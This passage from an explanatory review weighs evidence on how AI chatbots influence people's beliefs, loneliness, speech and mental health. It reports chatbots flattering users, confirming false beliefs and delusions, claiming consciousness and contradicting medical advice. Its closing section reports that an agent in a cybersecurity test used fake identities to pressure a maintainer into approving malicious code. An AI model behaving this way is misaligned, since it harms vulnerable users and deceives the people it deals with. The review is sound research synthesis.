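In the British research by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect on views about political issues remained after a month. David Rand, a senior author of that research and of the experiments on election campaigns, said around half remained in Britain and a third in the United States, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). "AI Weakens" reported a loss of confidence that lasted up to 21 days. In the research that preceded *Just the facts*, conspiracy beliefs stayed lower for at least two months, possibly because a believer who has learned why the flag on the moon seemed to wave has less reason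 to go back to thinking the landing was faked.

One small experiment appears to show an effect that grew over time. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated moral scenarios before and after discussing them with a chatbot. According to Intelligibberish's *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (2026), each of the 53 participants discussed four scenarios with a persuasive chatbot and four with a neutral one. The researchers then calculated an index of how far the ratings had moved in the intended direction.

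| When people gave their ratings | Persuasive chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.087 | −0.020 | 0.107 |
| Two weeks later | 0.158 | 0.030 | 0.128 |

Intelligibberish provides better evidence that the persuasive chatbot's effect lasted for two weeks than that it grew. The paper reports that the changes grew stronger over that time, but the index rose by 0.050 with the neutral chatbot and 0.071 with the persuasive one, so most of the growth probably had nothing to do with persuasion. The difference between the two chatbots barely changed, and the later comparison includes about 45 people and only just reaches statistical significance (p = .043).

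An unintended change in someone's view might last longer than these if the person never realises that a chatbot influenced them, and so never reconsiders. It might also fade sooner, because the original effect was smaller and the subject mattered less to them. The student with the strike summary, for example, may have forgotten the subject within a week.

### Whether small effects add up

Whether modest effects compound, as Karell suggested, depends on how often people meet the same lean and on how an earlier effect fades.

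Suppose someone talks once a month to a chatbot that leans towards strikers. Each conversation adds the same amount to her sympathy for them, and 40% of her accumulated shift survives each month. After the second conversation, her total shift is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 times the effect of one conversation. After the third, it is 1 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.56 times that effect. However long she continues, the total levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 times the effect of one conversation.

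Now suppose that 60% of each effect fades within a month but the remaining 40% never does. After twelve conversations, she has moved by 1 + 11 × 0.4 = 5.4 times the effect of one, and the total grows with each further conversation. A single follow-up at one month would show 40% of the effect remaining in both cases. Researchers would have to survey people at several later dates to tell the two cases apart.

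Both calculations assume that the twelfth conversation is as influential as the first. That seems unlikely if the chatbot keeps emphasising the same few facts, because someone who already knows about the strikers' low wages learns little from hearing about them again. Kalla's experiment shows no sign of a large build-up over eight weeks, but if most participants rarely discussed the policy, there was little influence to build up.

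### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Influence can also affect parts of life that aren't argued about in any message, such as how lonely people feel. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, didn't tell the model to persuade anyone.

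The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three kinds of conversation. The text version behaved as ChatGPT normally does. Prompts made one of the two voice versions more professional and the other more emotionally engaging. Some people talked about whatever they liked, some about personal topics, such as what they were grateful for, and some about impersonal ones, such as how historical events shaped technology.

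After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice version were less emotionally dependent on it and slightly less lonely than people who used text. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less dependent. The differences in loneliness were 0.03 to 0.04, which is tiny whether these are points on the four-point scale or standard deviations.

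Adjusting for time spent also weakens the comparison. People spent about 4.4 minutes a day with the text version and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so the version itself affected how long they talked. Random assignment therefore no longer guarantees that text and voice users who talked for equally long were alike. The text users may have been unusually keen to talk, and the voice users unusually reluctant.

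Heavier users were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, and lonely people may use a chatbot more. Across all the groups, both loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could have caused this, because they had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

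### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid one group to give up AI assistants for 14 days and a control group to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and detected messages that people sent to ChatGPT from other devices.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more among people who gave up AI than in the control group, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1. They also reported more in-person contact (0.18 SD) and social support (0.10 SD). Giving up AI had no clear effect on their mood, their broader well-being or how long they worked.

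Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD. This may not be just a lasting effect of the break, because people in the first group said they were still using AI less. However, ChatGPT usage records, which only some participants shared, showed no clear difference in use between the groups.

The experiment has several weaknesses:

- People knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, and may have expected a longer break to improve their social lives.
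- The researchers planned for a sample that could detect an effect of 0.3 SD, so an effect of 0.10 is near the limit of what they could measure, even with repeated surveys.
- The control group received a much smaller bonus for complying, $5.71 compared with $80, and only 74% of its members completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the other group. The researchers report similar results after correcting for this, but no correction can fully allow for unknown differences between those who stayed and those who left.
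- Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend on it most were probably missing.

If the effect is real, it probably has little to do with what ChatGPT said. About 84% of participants used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. When asked how their social interactions had changed, 7.7% of people in the two-week group mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants displace such exchanges.

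This is influence in the broad sense, since using a chatbot changes how much people see each other. It can happen without any intent to persuade or any slant in the content. But it isn't quite influence by communication, because a machine that produced the recipe without talking might have had the same effect.

Participants who had used ChatGPT for longer became less lonely when they gave it up, while the time they normally spent on it each day made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years. If so, a four-week trial could miss much of the effect, because it adds a few minutes of conversation to people's day without changing whom they usually turn to for help.

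### When the chatbot is agreeable or a companion

The content of a conversation may still affect people's relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, including one that followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Friends who sometimes disagree may seem like harder work by comparison. But affirming what users say is different from arguing that they should rely less on their friends. Most people preferred the sycophantic style when they had a choice, because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

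Evidence over longer periods is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, which the researchers link to less interaction with other people. Only 439 of the original participants answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers adjusted the results statistically for people who didn't return, but the study didn't assign participants to keep or give up their AI companions, so a bad year could have caused both the lower well-being and the continued use.

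## What conversation records, human speech and case reports show

Researchers can't ethically assign people at random to a chatbot that encourages their delusions, and they can't give ChatGPT to half a country and keep it from the rest. They therefore have to study the most serious effects of chatbots, and the most widespread ones, by analysing records of real conversations, counting words in recorded speech and describing individual patients. These observations show what people did after using a chatbot, but not what they would have done without one.

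### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful influence in about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers, most of them from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, considered three things that a conversation might distort:

- A user's beliefs, for example if Claude confirms that he has a rare disease on the strength of a few common symptoms.
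- A user's value judgements, for example if she lets Claude decide whether her partner's behaviour is acceptable.
- A user's actions, for example if he sends a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it, and it doesn't reflect what he wanted to say.

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. A small model first filtered out conversations where distortion was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot as severe.

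| What might be distorted | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 conversations | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Over 95% of Claude's grades were within one level of those given by human raters. This is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels, and small errors matter when severe cases are so rare. If Claude had wrongly graded one in twenty of the moderate cases of belief distortion as severe, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the cases graded severe. The first model also discarded about one in ten of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise measurement.

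The rates varied a lot by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

### Potential and actual harm

The grades describe what Claude and the user wrote, so a "severe" conversation could easily mislead someone but didn't necessarily do so. Shen and colleagues found that signs of manipulation in a transcript barely predicted how far people's beliefs moved, and the same may be true of these grades. The grades also cover only distortion, so they leave out most of the influence discussed so far, such as when a user changes his opinion because Claude told him something true and relevant.

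For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Claude also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Signs of distorted beliefs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" and reports of acting on a false belief. Signs of distorted actions were mostly expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from someone who had sent a message that Claude drafted. Claude found signs of distorted beliefs in roughly 720 conversations, about 10% of those with at least moderate potential for such distortion. It found signs of distorted actions in roughly 270, about 2% of the corresponding group.

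Anthropic describes these signs as reasonable evidence but not confirmation. Sharma and colleagues think the true figures are probably higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But the figure for beliefs could be too high in one respect, because someone who thanks Claude for revealing a conspiracy may have believed in it before the conversation.

Many of them probably had, since Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought. It rarely made things up outright. Users usually asked for Claude's verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely challenged the answer. Anthropic concludes that users are not "being passively manipulated" but give up their own judgement voluntarily, and that Claude goes along with it. This is a company's account of its own product, and it may be too generous, because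 a user who asks whether she is wrong hasn't asked Claude to take her side regardless of the facts.

### The rise over time and the users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers looked for a trend in over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, and it rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

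The new models may have contributed, but a new model should change the figures almost at once, and the rise took several months. Users talked more about risky subjects such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those subjects. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

Alternatively, the rated conversations may have changed while ordinary ones did not. Suppose 1,000 ratings from 2024 include 20 for troubling conversations and 400 complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, 800 ratings remain, and the same 20 conversations make up 2.5% of them instead of 2%. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell which of these explanations was right.

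Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Conversations in which someone seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values got fewer. This is almost true by definition, because the researchers identified many of those conversations from the user's regret. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation highly, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

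These ratings matter because training can reward whatever users like. However, in a test by Sharma and colleagues on 360 artificial prompts, one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training neither favoured nor discouraged this kind of answer overall.

### Chat logs from people with delusions

The Claude study covers a huge number of people but examines each conversation in isolation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead follows 19 people through 391,562 messages, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o. Each participant or their family had reported psychological harm. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study can't show how common delusions are or how these users differed from other people who talk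 to chatbots for hours a day.

About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of whether the AI was conscious. One person began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Another died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

A language model labelled every message. It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or hinting at feelings or consciousness. It labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but Moore and colleagues defined sycophancy broadly enough to include summarising what the user had just said. On a sample of messages, the labels matched the majority view of three human raters 78% of the time.

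When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was otherwise. Such messages might keep people talking, but people who are going to talk for a long time may also be more likely to send them. The same problem affects most comparisons within these logs. For example, a chatbot that tells a user he has made a historic discovery may be causing his delusion, or it may be responding to one he already has.

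### Whether the user or the chatbot leads

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these possibilities by looking at the order of the messages in what appear to be mostly the same logs. If the chatbot only echoes the user, its messages shouldn't help us predict what the user will say next once we know what the user has already said. But a statistical model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs clearly better than one that left it out.

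With about 390,000 messages, even a weak connection would pass this test, so the estimated size of the influence is more informative. The researchers estimated how strongly each delusional message raised the odds that later messages would also be delusional, and how quickly that influence faded. The table shows the effect of a single message, calculated from their estimates. A turn is one message from whichever side is being influenced. A value of 1.00 would mean no effect.

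| Influence of one delusional message | After one turn | After two turns | After three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | × 3.51 | × 1.32 | × 1.06 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.70 | × 1.25 | × 1.10 |
| User on his own later messages | × 2.13 | × 1.76 | × 1.53 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | × 2.60 | × 2.07 | × 1.74 |

If a user would otherwise have a 15% chance of writing something delusional, a delusional message from the chatbot would raise that to about 23% after one turn. The user's effect on the chatbot is stronger at first but fades faster, and by the third turn the chatbot's effect on the user is slightly larger. The effects add up over consecutive delusional messages.

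The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence on average. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, even without further encouragement. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to start delusional exchanges, which chatbots then tend to prolong. If that is right, making chatbots less agreeable would solve only part of the problem, because they would also need to be able to retract earlier statements.

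The order of events is weaker evidence than an experiment, as the researchers acknowledge. Conversations tend to stay on one subject, so a chatbot that is still discussing faster-than-light travel ten messages later may be continuing the topic rather than being influenced by its earlier claims. A sleepless night, or something else outside the conversation, could also make a user's messages more delusional for several hours and draw similar replies from the chatbot. The labels could be skewed too, because the model that assigned them also read the three previous messages, and an ambiguous reply such as "exactly" may look more delusional after a delusional message. The labels are also based on what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

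Delusions have often incorporated new technology, and Mehta and colleagues note that radio and television shaped what people had delusions about without necessarily causing them. Unlike radio and television, chatbots reply, but without them some of these 19 people might still have developed delusions about something else.

Researchers can vary what a chatbot says without putting anyone at risk by giving past conversations to other chatbots. *DelusionEval* (2026) presents newer chatbots with 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and compares their replies with the original ones. The newer chatbots still showed behaviour associated with such spirals, which makes it less likely that the problem was specific to one model. But no user reads the new replies, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have changed anyone's mind.

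### Whether people have started to talk like chatbots

A much milder kind of influence may have reached far more people. Chatbots overuse certain words, most famously "delve", and several researchers have looked for these words in people's speech. If someone says "delve" more often because he keeps reading it in ChatGPT's answers, the chatbot has changed his behaviour without anyone intending it or trying to persuade him.

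Written English is of little use for studying whether AI changes people's word choices, because a chatbot may have written it. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) therefore uses unscripted conversation from popular American podcasts about science and technology, whose speakers have probably come across a lot of AI-generated text. It compares the use of 34 words associated with AI before and after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and leaves out 2022 itself. Many of these words are rare even in writing, which makes them hard to study in speech. At 150 words a minute, a word used once per million words would come up about once in 110 hours of conversation.

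A simple comparison of two periods also can't show when a change began. Suppose people used a word 10 times per million words in late 2020, 12 times in late 2022 and 17 times in late 2024. Its use rose by 5 after ChatGPT's release, but at the earlier rate it would have reached 14 anyway, so only the remaining 3 could be due to chatbots. The earlier rise might also explain why chatbots use the word so often, since they are trained on what people write.

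*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tracks words month by month and scores each by how much ChatGPT's models favour it. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" became more common after ChatGPT's release and later fell back towards its old level. The fall began around the time OpenAI made GPT-4o available for free, when people were also starting to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. A gradual change in English unrelated to chatbots would be unlikely to reverse at that point. But people might have used the word less because they heard it less from chatbots, or because they didn't want to sound like one.

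Researchers might have noticed "delve" only because it happened to rise. The paper's broader test covers the 36 words with the highest scores. After the release, 28 of them became more common in speech and 8 became less common. The change was statistically clear for 13 of the words that rose and 2 of those that fell. If each word had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of at least 28 rising would have been about 1 in 1,700. Words don't move independently, so the true chance is higher. Across the vocabulary, words with higher scores also tended to rise more, which is evidence against a general shift towards formal speech as the explanation, unless the words ChatGPT favours are also the formal ones. Some words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common.

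Several other explanations remain:

- Podcasts may have changed their subjects or guests. After 2022, many of them started discussing AI, and some people must have said "delve" while joking about ChatGPT.
- Some apparently spontaneous remarks may come from notes that a chatbot helped to write.
- People may have picked up the words from articles, emails or colleagues without ever using a chatbot. This would still be influence by AI, but not through conversation.

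We can't tell from the podcasts which speakers used chatbots. For a stronger test, researchers could record the same people over several years and check whether heavy chatbot users increased their use of the words more than others did. They could also randomly give people chatbots that favour different words. This second design would resemble the experiments with assigned leans, and it would be harmless enough to run for a long time.

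### Three patients

Some doctors have published reports of patients who became psychotic, losing touch with reality through delusions or hallucinations, while using a chatbot heavily. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review of such reports, notes that "AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis. In the reported cases, users often begin with practical questions and move on to personal ones, and the chatbot's agreement then seems to strengthen their beliefs.

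*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In excerpts from his conversations, the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs or other substances brought on his manic episode, but the chatbot may have made him surer of his delusions and less willing to listen to his doctors.

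*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety. He thought online media contained coded messages for him, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic, but six weeks later he had improved little. By then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His psychosis began before this heavy use, so the chatbot more plausibly hindered his recovery than caused his illness. Even that is uncertain, since he may have turned to the chatbot because he was still unwell.

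In the third case, the chatbot use came before the symptoms. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week in which she had cold symptoms, couldn't sleep and was intermittently confused. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. On her phone, her parents found thousands of messages exchanged with a chatbot over the previous three months. It had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives and her ancestors' practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

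The subjects of her delusions seem to match the chatbot's replies, which is some evidence that it influenced what she believed. But she also had a fever and a fast heartbeat, and her doctors tested her extensively for a physical illness. Fever and lack of sleep can cause confusion and hallucinations, so the chatbot may have supplied the content of her delusions without causing the psychosis.

### What a collection of cases can establish

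In each of these cases, something other than the chatbot could explain the illness. This fits the mechanism proposed in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), in which a person's existing vulnerability interacts with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. The paper calls this mechanism provisional. It would be hard to disprove with case reports, because doctors can find some vulnerability in almost anyone who becomes psychotic.

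The patients in case reports are also unrepresentative. A doctor is more likely to write about a patient whose chatbot told her she had magical powers than about one whose chatbot told her to seek medical help. Moore and colleagues mention a broader search by Olsen and colleagues, who went through many psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. But chatbot use appeared in those notes only if a patient or relative mentioned it and the psychiatrist wrote it down.

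Some chatbot users will also develop psychosis for unrelated reasons. ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users, according to a figure that Sharma and colleagues cite. If one in 5,000 of them would develop psychosis in a given year anyway, there would be 160,000 cases even if ChatGPT had no effect. To find out whether chatbots cause additional cases, researchers would need to compare the rate of new psychosis among similar people who use chatbots different amounts, and to measure their use before they became ill.

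In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of families and users, alleging that ChatGPT had caused or contributed to dependency, delusions and suicide. These are allegations, and each side has reason to emphasise the messages that help its case. The complete chat logs, which the lawsuits may reveal, would be useful evidence of what ChatGPT said. To judge ChatGPT's effect on someone, a court would also have to consider what the person was like beforehand and what else was happening in their life.

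### An agent that tried to persuade someone unasked

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent in a cybersecurity test had created fake online identities and used them to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone (Alspach, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, 2026). The maintainer refused. The agent had been working without the usual cybersecurity filters, under conditions unlike those of public use, according to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026).
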